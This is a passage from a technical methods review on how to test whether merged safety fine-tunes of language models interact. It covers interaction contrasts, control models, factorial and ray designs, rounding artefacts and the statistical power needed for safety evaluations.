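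Liu and colleagues penalize fine-tunes whose weight updates don't have perpendicular columns. They argue that this also tends to make different task vectors perpendicular. With this penalty, the merged version of their largest CLIP model rose in accuracy from 84.07% to 88.23%. Its normalized accuracy, which compares the merge with the individual fine-tunes, rose from 89.19% to 100.08%. They interpret this as almost no interference.

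That interpretation doesn't account for a change in the individual models. Dividing each merge's accuracy by its normalized accuracy suggests that the average accuracy of the individual fine-tunes fell from roughly 94% to 88%. (This calculation is not in the paper, and it is approximate because normalized accuracy averages separate ratios for each task.) More than half of the improvement in normalized accuracy would then come from less accurate fine-tunes rather than a better merge.

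Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, train an ordinary network to imitate the activations of a linearized one, and also penalize side effects. Their comparison shows how much the training method matters when eight task vectors are added at full strength:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base | 48.4% |
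| Sum of ordinary fine-tunes | 32.0% |
| Sum of linearized fine-tunes | 77.4% |
| Sum of linearized fine-tunes with the penalty of Porrello and colleagues | 86.0% |
| Sum of fine-tunes trained by imitation and penalty | 88.3% |

The sum of ordinary fine-tunes scored below the base model, although a smaller coefficient raised its score to 73.5%. Antagonism between two behaviors merged at full strength may therefore be a property of ordinary fine-tuning that has little to do with the behaviors.

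In a preliminary test on a language model with 1 billion weights, Sommariva and colleagues merged a fine-tune for helpfulness with one for verbosity. Without the penalty, the imitation method achieved a trade-off between the two preferences close to that of linearized fine-tuning. They didn't calculate an interaction contrast, so the result doesn't show whether the two effects added.

### Why safety behaviors don't fit the premise

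It is reasonable to assume that a fine-tune for recognizing cars and another for recognizing handwritten digits apply to separate inputs. But refusal, honesty and harm recognition can all affect the response to a single prompt. When a user asks which household chemicals make a toxic gas, for example, one fine-tune may help the model recognize the danger, another may make it decline, and a third may stop it from giving a false reason for declining.

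If A and B both act on harmful prompts, disentanglement requires the merged model to match both A alone and B alone on those prompts, which is possible only if A and B already give the same outputs. Developers also would not want disentanglement here, because they merge in a second protective fine-tune to change how the first one responds to harmful prompts.

In the earlier example, A fulfils 20 of 100 harmful requests, B fulfils 10, and a merge that follows Bliss exactly fulfils 5. If we label each response as harmful or not, the merge must differ from A on at least 15 requests and from B on at least 5. Its disentanglement error is therefore at least 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, even though A and B act independently and the merge is safer than either.

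Liu and colleagues prove disentanglement for a linearized network in which different tasks rely on separate internal features, but note that the guarantee fails when tasks share features. Two safety fine-tunes could easily share a feature that detects harmful intent. Disentanglement is a more sensible goal when merging safety with an unrelated skill, because training the skill should leave responses to harmful prompts unchanged.

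### When "synergy" means a helpful side effect

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SyMerge*, argue that merging should aim for more than non-interference. In their theoretical analysis, there is synergy if adding A's task vector to the base lowers the loss on B's task:

L_B(θ0 + τA) < L_B(θ0)

The condition involves only the base and A alone. It describes a helpful side effect and can hold whether the merge does better or worse than expected from the two effects. By this definition, a refusal fine-tune that slightly improves jailbreak resistance is synergistic with a jailbreak-resistance fine-tune even if no one merges them.

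Side effects of this kind may be useful for choosing what to merge. Across 20 image tasks, Jung and colleagues found a correlation of 0.863 between how well models transferred to each other's tasks and how well their merges performed. They explain the link with cross-task linearity, meaning that the averaged model's output is the average of its parents' outputs. If this holds and the loss is convex, the merge's loss on B's task can't exceed the average of its parents' losses. A helpful side effect lowers that average but doesn't guarantee that the merge's own loss will fall. The argument also includes no comparison between the merge and an additive prediction.

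Such a side effect can even make the interaction contrast antagonistic. Suppose the loss on B's task depends on a single weight x and equals 0.5 + (x − 1)². The base model has x = 0, B moves x to 1, where the loss is lowest, and A moves x by 0.2 in the same direction.

| Model | x | Loss on B's task |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 1.50 |
| A | 0.2 | 1.14 |
| B | 1 | 0.50 |
| Sum of A and B | 1.2 | 0.54 |

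A lowers the loss by 0.36 on the base model, which satisfies the definition of synergy. But B alone already reaches the minimum, so adding A overshoots it and raises the loss. Simple addition predicts a loss of 0.14, and the actual loss is 0.40 higher. This contrast equals τAᵀHτB, since H is 2 and the task vectors are 0.2 and 1.

The same result holds for any number of weights if B's loss is quadratic and B reaches its minimum. A alone then changes B's loss by ½τAᵀHτA − τAᵀHτB. The curvature at a minimum can't be negative, so A can lower the loss only if the cross term τAᵀHτB is positive. A positive cross term also makes the merged model's loss higher than simple addition predicts. *SyMerge* doesn't draw this conclusion. *DisTaC* (2025) uses a similar expansion around the base and notes that the cross term can have either sign in general. Real losses aren't exactly quadratic, but the example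 shows why the two meanings of synergy need separate names.

### Measuring overlap in the weights

Some researchers try to predict interference from the task vectors alone. *Model Merging* (2026) uses singular vectors, which split a fine-tune's change to a weight matrix into simple pieces. Each piece responds to one pattern, v, in the layer's input and writes another, u, to its output with strength σ. Singular task interference measures how much the input and output patterns of different fine-tunes overlap, weighting stronger pieces more heavily. It is zero when the patterns are perpendicular. Pieces whose patterns coincide reinforce or cancel each other, depending on their signs.

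*Model Merging* calls this measure heuristic and notes that the field has no established formal definition of interference. Its main evidence for the measure is that merges improve when the overlap is reduced. But the measure works on one layer at a time, so it would miss the interaction in the two-layer example, where each fine-tune changed a different layer.

Merging two identical fine-tunes shows a larger disagreement about what counts as interference. Singular task interference is high because the fine-tunes' singular vectors overlap completely. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) instead measures how much the task vectors vary at each weight, and this variance is zero for identical fine-tunes. The variance can be positive when only one fine-tune changes a weight, even if the other has no effect on what that weight does.

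*Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a third definition, the average squared difference between the outputs of the merged layer and A's layer on A's inputs. If the merge is a full-strength sum, that difference comes entirely from τB, so it measures B's side effect. If the merge is an average, the difference also includes the dilution of A. None of these measures is an interaction contrast, and a high value doesn't show whether a merge will be less safe than predicted.

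### Why TIES and DARE need different predictions

So far, the merged weights have been exactly θ0 + aτA + bτB. Other merge methods can produce effects that don't add, even if the score is a linear function of the weights.

In TIES, the main cause is sign election. Suppose that A raises one weight by 4 and the score rises by one point for every unit of that weight. B's change to the same weight determines how much of A's survives:

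| B's change | Plain sum | TIES result | A's contribution to the TIES result | Interaction contrast under TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 7 | 3.5 | 2 | −3.5 |
| −3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | +3 |
| −5 | −1 | −5 | 0 | −4 |

TIES averages the two changes in the first row, keeps only A's in the second and only B's in the third. The plain sum would have a contrast of zero in every row, so the contrasts come from the merge rule alone and don't measure how the two behaviors affect each other inside the network.

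Trimming creates an apparent interaction if the merge is compared with untrimmed parents. If A and B raise a linear score by 10 and 6 points before trimming but by 8 and 5 after, adding the trimmed vectors raises it by 13 points instead of 16, and the 3-point shortfall looks like antagonism. Comparing the merge with trimmed parents removes this error. Trimming can also change which sign TIES chooses. In the last row of the table, if TIES had trimmed B's −5 to zero, it would have kept A's +4.

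DARE's random deletions don't depend on the other fine-tune, so in a linear model the fine-tunes' effects add on average, but not necessarily in a single run. If DARE deletes 90% of the changes, a change of 4 becomes 0 nine times out of ten and 40 otherwise. A might keep the change when tested alone and lose it in the merge, creating an apparent interaction of 40 points. Using the same random deletions for the single models and the merge prevents this when DARE's outputs are added directly. If sign election follows, as in some combined methods, A's contribution depends on B again.

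## Which models must be compared for a fair test?

Many merging studies average two fine-tunes and compare the result with the two full-strength parents. That comparison can help a developer choose which model to release, but it can't identify an interaction, because the average contains only half of each fine-tune. (Percentages for fine-tunes are invented unless they come with a named source.)

Suppose the base refuses 40% of harmful requests, A 80%, B 90%, and their average 60%. The parents' mean is 85%, so the merge seems to have lost 25 points. To see where those points could have gone, take the interaction contrast at half strength, solve it for the merge's score, and subtract the parents' mean from both sides:

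Y(½,½) − ½[Y(1,0) + Y(0,1)] = interaction contrast + {Y(½,0) − ½[Y(1,0) + Y(0,0)]} + {Y(0,½) − ½[Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)]}

Each term in curly brackets involves the base and just one fine-tune. The first is the gap between A at half strength and the midpoint between the base and full-strength A. It is zero if A's effect grows in a straight line with its coefficient, and negative if the first half of A does less than the second. These two dilution terms stay unknown until someone evaluates A and B at half strength, and the four scores above fit very different values:

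| A at half strength | B at half strength | A's dilution term | B's dilution term | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −10 | −15 | 0 |
| 70% | 75% | +10 | +10 | −45 |
| 42% | 43% | −18 | −22 | +15 |

In every row the last three columns add up to −25. The same shortfall is compatible with additivity, severe antagonism or synergy.

A published example shows why single-component scores matter. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) added four public adapters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one each for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine. The base model solved 70.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. With all four adapters at full strength, the score fell by 10.5 points, which the paper describes as substantial interference. Alone, the adapters changed the score by −4.7, −2.2, −5.3 and +1.6 points, which sum to −10.6,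 so the whole drop could be the sum of their separate side effects. (This calculation is not in the paper, and the code adapter's score comes from a later run with slightly different test software.) Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so there could still be an undetected interaction of several points.

At half strength, the merge scored 70.5%, almost the same as the base model. The paper reports a score at that strength for only one of the four adapters on its own, the code adapter, which scored 68.3%. Without the other three adapters' scores, readers can't tell whether the adapters' side effects had faded or were offsetting one another.

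### Matching the coefficients

Matching the controls' coefficients to the merge's is easy to get wrong with LoRA adapters. Averaging the thin matrices, which *Latent Merger* (2026) distinguishes from averaging the weight changes, gives

¼P(A)Q(A) + ¼P(B)Q(B) + ¼P(A)Q(B) + ¼P(B)Q(A)

Ignoring cross terms, this "half-and-half" merge contains only a quarter of each fine-tune. Comparing it with half-strength controls would therefore make dilution look as if the behaviors were weakening one another.

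Even with equal coefficients, one fine-tune can change the merged model's weights more than another. In the merge by Aharon and colleagues, the mathematics adapter's task vector had a length (the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes) of 16.6, while the other three had lengths between 1.1 and 1.7. Choudhary and colleagues found that their refusal fine-tune changed each layer more than their harm-recognition fine-tune did. Unequal lengths don't bias the interaction contrast, but they make it misleading to describe a merge as an equal mixture, so a study should report both lengths and coefficients.

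### Changing the partner

The four-model comparison can show that A and B interact, but not whether the interaction depends on what B learned. To test that, researchers can keep A, replace B, and calculate a new four-model contrast for each substitute. If the contrast is −9 points with B and −8 with an unrelated fine-tune, only one point is specific to B.

The closest substitutes are the exact self-merge, which checks the code, and the retrained copy, which shows any loss from combining separate training runs.

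Merging A with a random task vector can rule out the possibility that any change of B's size would weaken A. The random vector should have the same length as B in each weight matrix, because trained adapters often change some layers much more than others. Zhou and Rodolà matched lengths this way when they diluted adapters that cause emergent misalignment. They also scaled those adapters down without a partner. In both controls, the broad misalignment faded faster than the narrow behavior the adapters had learned directly, so the pattern didn't require a partner with any particular content.

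Random changes lack the structure that training produces, so the next substitute is a fine-tune for an unrelated task. Zhou and Rodolà used several, including one for mathematics and one for retrieving documents. An unrelated fine-tune can still affect the behaviors being tested. At its natural size, a 10% share of the retrieval adapter removed both misaligned behaviors, and the researchers could measure how quickly each one faded only after rescaling the adapter. Each substitute therefore needs its own single-component control.

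Two fine-tunes from the same team may also share a component that neither was meant to teach. Both might use the same chat format and answers written by the same larger model, which happens to be cautious. Call the shared part c and the specific parts s(A) and s(B):

τA = c + s(A) and τB = c + s(B)

½τA + ½τB = c + ½s(A) + ½s(B)

The average contains all of the shared part c, while each half-strength control contains half of it. A full-strength sum contains c twice. Suppose c raises refusal by 2 points at half strength and by 12 at full strength, and all other effects add. The contrast for the average is then 12 − 2 − 2 = 8 points, even though the two specific parts don't interact.

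To detect this, researchers can train a neutral fine-tune on content unrelated to safety, keeping the format, teacher, number of examples and settings the same. If A merged with the neutral fine-tune also shows 8 points of synergy, the shared component is the likely cause. Researchers must also test the neutral model alone, because even harmless training examples can change how often a model refuses. *CT-Merging* (2026) provides some evidence that shared components matter. It estimates which directions several adapters have in common and treats them separately when merging. Its merges were less accurate when random directions replaced the estimated ones.

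### Trimming each fine-tune alone

For TIES and similar methods, the single-component controls need the same trimming as the merge, because trimming alone can weaken a behavior. Zhou and Rodolà trimmed one adapter to the largest quarter of its changes without merging it. This preserved 74% of its broad misalignment on Qwen2.5-14B and 57% on Llama-3.1-8B. With untrimmed controls, those losses of 26% and 43% would be wrongly attributed to merging.

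When TIES is applied to only one fine-tune, there are no conflicting signs to resolve. This control therefore removes the effect of trimming from the contrast, but not the effect of the sign vote. Merging the same trimmed vectors by plain addition shows how much of the contrast is due to the vote.

### Training on both datasets at once

Training one model on both A's and B's examples helps to explain why a merge performs badly. If joint training produces both behaviors, the base model can learn both, and the merge failed to combine them. If joint training fails too, the two sets of examples may conflict, or the training may have been inadequate.

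The joint model isn't a no-interaction prediction, since the two behaviors can strengthen or weaken each other during training as well. It also needn't resemble the merge. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* derives the relation for losses that are quadratic around the base:

θ(joint) = [wH(A) + (1 − w)H(B)]⁻¹ [wH(A)θ(A) + (1 − w)H(B)θ(B)]

Here w is A's share of the training data, θ(A) and θ(B) are the weights that minimize each loss, and H(A) and H(B) are the Hessians of the two losses. If the Hessians are equal, they cancel and leave wθ(A) + (1 − w)θ(B), an ordinary weighted average. Otherwise, joint training stays closer to θ(A) in directions where A's loss curves sharply and closer to θ(B) where B's does, which a merge with one coefficient per fine-tune can't do.

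Researchers also need to know how much two joint models would differ by chance. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), which tests theories of merging, compared a joint model with the average of separately trained specialists. The distance between them was 1.24 times the distance between two training runs that differed only in their random seed. By this measure, the joint and averaged models were fairly close, although the directions of their changes were less alike than those of two runs with different seeds.

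The choice of measure can also affect the comparison. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no clear difference between merged and joint models in the share of tasks completed, but the merged models scored lower on partial progress. Their scores were close to the average of the specialists' scores, as we would expect if merging mainly averaged the specialists' competence.

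### Checking the adapters before merging them

A fine-tune's name is weak evidence of what it does. When Aharon and colleagues tested their four adapters alone, they found a clear gain on the intended task only for mathematics. Even that gain was smaller than the score's standard error of 1.6 points, rising from 15.4% to 16.4% on a harder mathematics test. The code adapter scored 59.8% on a programming test and the base model scored 62.8%, but the difference was within the noise. The general-language adapter had a borderline gain, and the medical adapter had no medical test at all. If a merge of these adapters solved no more programming problems than the base model, that would not be evidence that merging had destroyed a skill.

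Some adapters are unsuitable for any merging study. One candidate had a task vector of length 0.02, so it was practically identical to the base model. Its interaction contrast with any other adapter would be close to zero, which a reader could mistake for additivity. Another was listed online as an adapter for Llama-3.1, but its settings file gave Llama-3 as the base. Adding it to the four approved adapters lowered the GSM8K score from 61.5% to 38.1%. A quick comparison of next-token probabilities on short prompts didn't expose the problem, so Aharon and colleagues recommend reading the declared base from the settings file. In a random sample of 80 public adapters, only six passed both checks for the intended base model and size.

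### Rounding can create an interaction

Models often store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008. Suppose a base weight is exactly 1, and A and B each raise it by 0.003. With either change alone, the weight rounds back to 1, but with both it reaches 1.006, which rounds up to 1.008. Rounding has made two changes that should add look like coalism, in which neither component works alone. Half-strength controls are especially vulnerable to rounding because their changes are smaller.

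Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, measured how rounding affects single adapters trained to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B". They compared each adapter kept separate from the base with the same adapter written into the base's bf16 weights. Before looking at the results, they decided that the two versions had to agree on at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts and differ by no more than 2 points on each of three main scores. Only 3 of 51 checkpoints passed.

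Most of the differences in scores were small, and agreement never fell below 92.4%. But for one training method on Gemma-2-2B, writing the adapter into the weights raised the rate of following unfamiliar hints by an average of 5.9 points. Gupta and colleagues think rounding had erased part of a small, widely spread update. Researchers could easily mistake an error of that size for an interaction. They can avoid the error by evaluating all the models with 32-bit weights or by keeping the adapters separate from the base. Computing the merge in 32 bits isn't enough if the software then saves the result in bf16.

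### Four models, a grid or a ray

The four-model comparison is a 2×2 factorial design, long used in clinical trials. Statisticians often report its results on a different scale from the interaction contrast. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a historical review, defines the main effect of A as the average of its effects without B and with B, and the interaction as half the difference between them. An interaction of 4 points on this scale therefore equals an interaction contrast of 8 points.

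A's main effect can be zero even when A changes the model's behavior. If A raises refusal by 10 points on its own and lowers it by 10 points when B is present, the average is zero. Safety studies should report both effects alongside any average.

A 2×2 design tests one pair of coefficients. If researchers use five coefficients for each fine-tune, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, they get a 5×5 grid of 25 models: the base, four versions of A alone, four of B alone, and 16 merges. Every merge has its matching controls, so the grid yields 16 interaction contrasts. It also shows whether an interaction appears at every strength or only where the combined update is large. If researchers retrain both fine-tunes with new seeds, they need another grid for each new pair, but the base stays the same.

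A ray is a set of mixtures that keeps the ratio of the two coefficients fixed and varies their total. The common practice of keeping a + b = 1 instead fixes the total and varies the ratio. Along a ray, researchers can fit a dose-response curve to the mixture and find the point where it reaches a chosen effect, as Loewe's rule requires. Testing four equal mixtures, from (0.25, 0.25) to (1, 1), takes 13 models: the base, the four mixtures and eight single-component controls.

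*Synergy detection* (Makariadou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) recommends grids for early drug experiments, when nobody knows which ratio matters, and rays when earlier results suggest a ratio. Rays also extend more easily to three or more components. The paper favors grids partly because they need only one series of dilutions per drug, which saves laboratory work. This advantage doesn't apply to merges, where any coefficient is equally easy to set and most of the work is in evaluation.

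Whatever the layout, they advise testing each drug alone first, under the same conditions as the combination. Their ideal series has seven doses, with two on the flat part at each end of the dose-response curve and three on the steep part between. In a merging study, the series may have to end on the steep part if the model breaks down before the effect levels off.

### More than two behaviors

Averaging makes merges harder to compare as the number of fine-tunes grows, because each fine-tune's coefficient shrinks. *SimMerge* (2026), a method for choosing merge rules, reports that merges fall further behind the specialist model as the number of models increases from two to four. In an equal average, that increase cuts each coefficient from ½ to ¼, so dilution alone could produce such a decline. A factorial design avoids dilution by giving each fine-tune the same coefficient in every merge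 that includes it. With five fine-tunes, for example, each coefficient might be 0.4 when the fine-tune is included and 0 when it is left out. If the merge of all five no longer works as a language model, the coefficient is too high.

With three fine-tunes, the sum of the single effects is no longer enough to isolate a three-way interaction. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of instructions in prompts, adds the effects of three constraints tested separately and calls the whole departure from that sum the three-way interaction. But that departure also contains the interactions of all three pairs. Writing Y(AB) for the merge of A and B at their chosen coefficients, and Y(0) for the base, the three-way contrast is

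Y(ABC) − Y(AB) − Y(AC) − Y(BC) + Y(A) + Y(B) + Y(C) − Y(0)

It measures how much adding C changes the interaction between A and B.

Five behaviors can be combined in 32 ways. A half-fraction design tests 16 of them, for example those with an odd number of fine-tunes: five singles, ten triples and the merge of all five. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used this design to test five changes to how a small language model is built and trained, with two seeds for each of the 16 models. These changes were training choices rather than merges, but the statistics are the same.

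The gains mostly added up, with small interactions that reappeared in the second set of runs. One change, an extra gate in the network's attention layers, lowered the loss by 0.019 when added alone to the basic model, but its average benefit across the 16 combinations was indistinguishable from zero. Testing the gate only on the basic model would have overstated its benefit in combination with the other changes.

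A half-fraction cannot separate some effects from one another. If each fine-tune is coded as +1 when present and −1 when absent, the product of the five codes is +1 in all 16 chosen models. The product of A's and B's codes therefore equals the product of C's, D's and E's in every model, so the A–B interaction and the three-way interaction of C, D and E are calculated identically. This is called aliasing. All ten pair interactions can be estimated, but only if the matching three-way interactions are negligible. As Sengupta points out, repeating the same 16 combinations reduces noise but does not separate aliased effects.

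This assumption can fail badly for safety. Suppose A and B have no effect on attack success. C makes the model play along with fiction, D teaches it chemistry, and E makes it write detailed instructions. Attack success is 5% unless C, D and E are all present, when it is 45%. Only two of the 16 models contain C, D and E. One of them has neither A nor B, and the other has both. The usual analysis would therefore give a 20-point interaction contrast between A and B, even though neither affects attack success. A real pair interaction can also cancel against a three-way interaction, leaving an estimate near zero.

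Three-way effects are most likely when a behavior needs several conditions at once, when scores are near 0% or 100%, or when the weight changes are large. If the score changes smoothly, reducing the coefficients shrinks three-way effects faster than pairwise ones, because a three-way term scales with the cube of the coefficient and a pairwise term with its square. To separate aliased effects, researchers have to test the other 16 combinations, or at least those relevant to a suspicious result.

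There is another way to choose 16 models: the base, the five singles and the ten pairs. This gives a direct contrast for every pair, with no assumption about three-way effects, but each contrast uses only four scores. If every score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Models | Standard error of a pair's contrast | What the contrast measures |
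|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 32 | 1.4 points | The pair's interaction, averaged over the other three fine-tunes |
| Half-fraction | 16 | 2 points | The same average, mixed with one three-way interaction |
| Base, singles and pairs | 16 | 4 points | The pair's interaction with the other three absent |

The last design is safer for finding out how particular pairs behave. It can't detect a danger that appears only when three fine-tunes are merged, so anyone planning to release the merge of all five needs to test that merge too.

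### When the order matters

An earlier attempt to measure how changes to a model combine came from Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*. They applied methods for editing facts, removing hazardous knowledge and compressing models one after another, in 417 combinations. For two changes, i and j, and a score between 0 and 1, they defined two measures:

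- Order-free error is 1 minus the score under the better of the two orders.
- Order sensitivity is the absolute difference between the scores for "i then j" and "j then i".

For methods with an adjustable strength, both become areas calculated from curves. (The printed formula for order-free error uses the worse order, but the text describes the better one, and only that reading fits the published results.)

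The measures reveal different problems. When the researchers combined fact editing by fine-tuning with an unlearning method called Gradient Difference, the order-free error for the edits was 0.01 and the order sensitivity was 0.67, which means the edits succeeded 99% of the time in one order and 32% in the other. A general-knowledge test often did not detect such differences. For one pairing of editing and compression, its scores were the same in both orders, while the edits' success rate differed by 24 points.

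Neither measure identifies an interaction. Order-free error includes the effect each change would have alone. Low order sensitivity means only that both orders give similar results, and both may be bad. When finished task vectors are simply added, order sensitivity is always zero because τA + τB = τB + τA.

Order matters if a developer trains B on top of A, or merges several models in sequence. Averaging A with B and then averaging the result with C gives A, B and C coefficients of ¼, ¼ and ½. Changing the order changes which fine-tune gets the largest coefficient, so the controls have to use the final coefficients.

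### A protocol for one pair

1. Choose the safety measure, the scale, the no-interaction rule and the merge method in advance. Decide how large an interaction would matter.
2. Confirm that both fine-tunes started from the same base. Record the length of each task vector and test each fine-tune on the behavior it was supposed to learn.
3. Evaluate A and B alone at several coefficients. Choose values that leave room for the safety score to move in both directions and don't damage capability.
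4. Build the merge from complete weight changes, not averaged thin matrices. Use the same number format for every model, and check that writing adapters into the weights doesn't change the answers.
5. Merge A with itself at half strength twice. The result should match A at full strength, apart from randomness in the evaluation.
6. Evaluate the base, A at coefficient a, B at coefficient b, and the merge at (a,b), all on the same prompts and with the same attack and judge. Include harmless prompts and a capability test.
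7. Calculate the interaction contrast and the difference from the chosen prediction. If the merge method trims or deletes weight changes, use single-component models that have gone through the same step.
8. Repeat the comparison with a retrained copy of A, a random vector, an unrelated fine-tune and a neutral fine-tune from the same pipeline in place of B.
9. Train new copies of A and B with different seeds and repeat the main comparison. Use a grid or a ray to see whether the result holds at other coefficients.
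10. Train one model on both datasets if the question is whether the behaviors can coexist.
11. Publish the coefficients, the task vectors' lengths and every model's results on each prompt, including the controls that showed nothing unusual.

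## How much data does it take to call an interaction real, or absent?

Suppose a study follows that protocol and finds an interaction contrast of 6 points. Repeating the evaluation with other prompts, or with retrained fine-tunes, would give a somewhat different number, and the true contrast might be zero. (Numbers without a named source are again invented.)

The standard error of a score is the typical size of its chance error. For a rate p measured on n prompts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2 points for 400 prompts and a rate near 20%. The contrast combines four scores. If their errors are independent, their squared standard errors add, even for scores that are subtracted, so the contrast has a standard error of √(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4 points.

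The usual test calls a contrast significant when its estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the estimate to pass that threshold 80% of the time (80% power), the true contrast must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), because an estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the truth only 20% of the time. With 400 prompts per model, researchers can reliably detect only interactions of about 11 points or more. Detecting a 5-point interaction would take about 2,000 prompts per model, since halving the standard error takes four times the data.

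### Why interactions need more data than main effects

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018) gives a rule of thumb for when the interaction is half as large as the main effect, which here is A's effect averaged over models with and without B. Let N be the total number of responses, split equally among the four models, and σ the standard deviation of a single response.

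1. The main effect compares N/2 responses from models with A to N/2 from models without it. Its standard error is √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.
2. The interaction contrast combines four groups of N/4 responses. Its standard error is √(4σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N, twice as large.
3. An interaction half the size of the main effect, with twice the standard error, is four times harder to distinguish from noise.
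4. Standard errors shrink with the square root of N, so making up a factor of 4 takes 4² = 16 times the data.

A study with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for such an interaction. The few estimates that reach significance are also, on average, more than three times the true size. With the 4-point standard error above, a true interaction of 2.8 points would be estimated at about 9.6 points, on average, in the studies that found it significant.

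The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction, as Gelman (2023) explains in a follow-up post. If A lowers attack success by 25 points without B and by 15 with B, the main effect is 20 points, the interaction is 10, and detecting the interaction takes 16 times as much data as detecting the main effect. If the two reductions are 30 and 10 points, the interaction is as large as the main effect and takes four times as much data. If they are 40 and 0, the interaction is twice as large as the main effect and takes the same amount of data.

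Merging papers usually measure A's effect on the base model alone instead of averaging over B. In the example, that effect has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the interaction contrast's standard error is only √2 times as large. Detecting an interaction half the size of the effect then takes eight times as many prompts per model. It also takes four models instead of two, so the total number of responses again rises by a factor of 16.

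Instead of doing this calculation, some researchers check whether A's effect is significant in one condition but not the other. Suppose A lowers attack success by 9 points on the base and by 5 points when B is present, each with a standard error of 2.8. The first effect is significant and the second isn't, but they differ by only 4 points with a standard error of 4, so the difference isn't significant. The research-methods blog Data Colada lists this mistake among the likely reasons that so many small studies report interactions.

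### More prompts, or more samples per prompt?

Giving all four models the same prompts reduces noise without requiring more prompts. A prompt that is unusually easy to refuse lowers all four scores, and the contrast largely cancels this shared error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this pairing for comparing two models. For an interaction, researchers can calculate the contrast for each prompt and average the results. The standard error is the standard deviation of the per-prompt contrasts divided by √n, where n is the number of prompts.

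Sampling several responses to each prompt also helps, but only up to a point. Extending Miller's formula from two models to four gives

variance of the contrast = [ω² + (σ²(0) + σ²(A) + σ²(B) + σ²(AB))/K] / n

Here K is the number of responses per prompt, and each σ² is the average variance among one model's repeated responses to a prompt. The remaining term, ω², is how much the true contrast varies from prompt to prompt. Raising K shrinks everything except ω², while raising n shrinks everything. Suppose each σ² is 0.08 and ω² is also 0.08, which is consistent with rates near 20%:

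| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Standard error | Detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 different ones for each model | 1 | 4.0 points | 11.2 points |
| 400 shared | 1 | 3.2 points | 8.9 points |
| 400 shared | 4 | 2.0 points | 5.6 points |
| 400 shared | unlimited | 1.4 points | 4.0 points |
| 1,600 shared | 1 | 1.6 points | 4.4 points |

For the same compute, generating one response to each of 1,600 prompts gives a smaller error than generating four responses to each of 400. Still, good prompts can be scarce, and repeated sampling is often worthwhile. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that randomness in the responses usually adds more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions does. On a set of 164 programming problems, pairing lowered the smallest significant difference between two models from 11 points to 8, and averaging repeated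 responses lowered it further, to between 2 and 4.

An alternative is to lower the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the average rate at which decisions flipped between refusing and complying was 19.4% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 0. But Miller warns that a lower temperature changes the behavior being measured and may only move the noise elsewhere. In one of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature triples the part of the variance that repeated sampling can't remove.

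Rewording the same requests adds less information than writing new ones. If 400 prompts are 40 harmful requests in ten wordings each, and a model treats all ten alike, the study has only 40 independent prompts, and its standard errors should be about three times as large as they would be if all 400 were independent. Miller found a ratio of that size on a real test in which many questions referred to the same passage. Treating each request, with all its wordings, as a single unit corrects the problem.

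Many safety tests are too small even for simple comparisons. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how fine-tuning on harmful advice changes behavior, and used 35 harmful requests in one of the tests. Comparing two models on those requests could reliably detect only differences of 11 to 23 points. With similar noise, an interaction among four models would have to be about 16 to 33 points. (The second range is not in the paper.)

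### Why more prompts can't replace retraining

Testing on a large set of prompts can show that two particular fine-tunes, A and B, interact, but not that refusal training and jailbreak training interact in general, because another run of the same training might produce fine-tunes that combine differently. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction between claims about a single trained model and claims about the procedure that produced it.

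Retraining a model with a different random seed can change its safety score considerably. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions with five random seeds and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the share of requests fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave each of 75 base models the same safety training twice, with different seeds. The safety-training seed changed only the order of the examples, yet it accounted for 19% of the variation in how often models failed to refuse.

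The problem is worse for some measures than others. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), two seeds of the same recipe differed by up to 8 points on a test of over-refusal but by only about 2 points on harmful responses. Kaplan's repeated fine-tunes agreed within their margins of error, although those margins were wide for harmful requests. None of these studies measured how much an interaction contrast varies between seeds, so anyone studying merging would have to measure it.

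Suppose the contrast varies between retrained pairs with a standard deviation of 5 points. With one pair, the standard error for the recipe can't fall below 5 points, however many prompts the study uses. With five independently trained pairs, tested on the 1,600 shared prompts from the table, the standard error would be at most 2.7 points.

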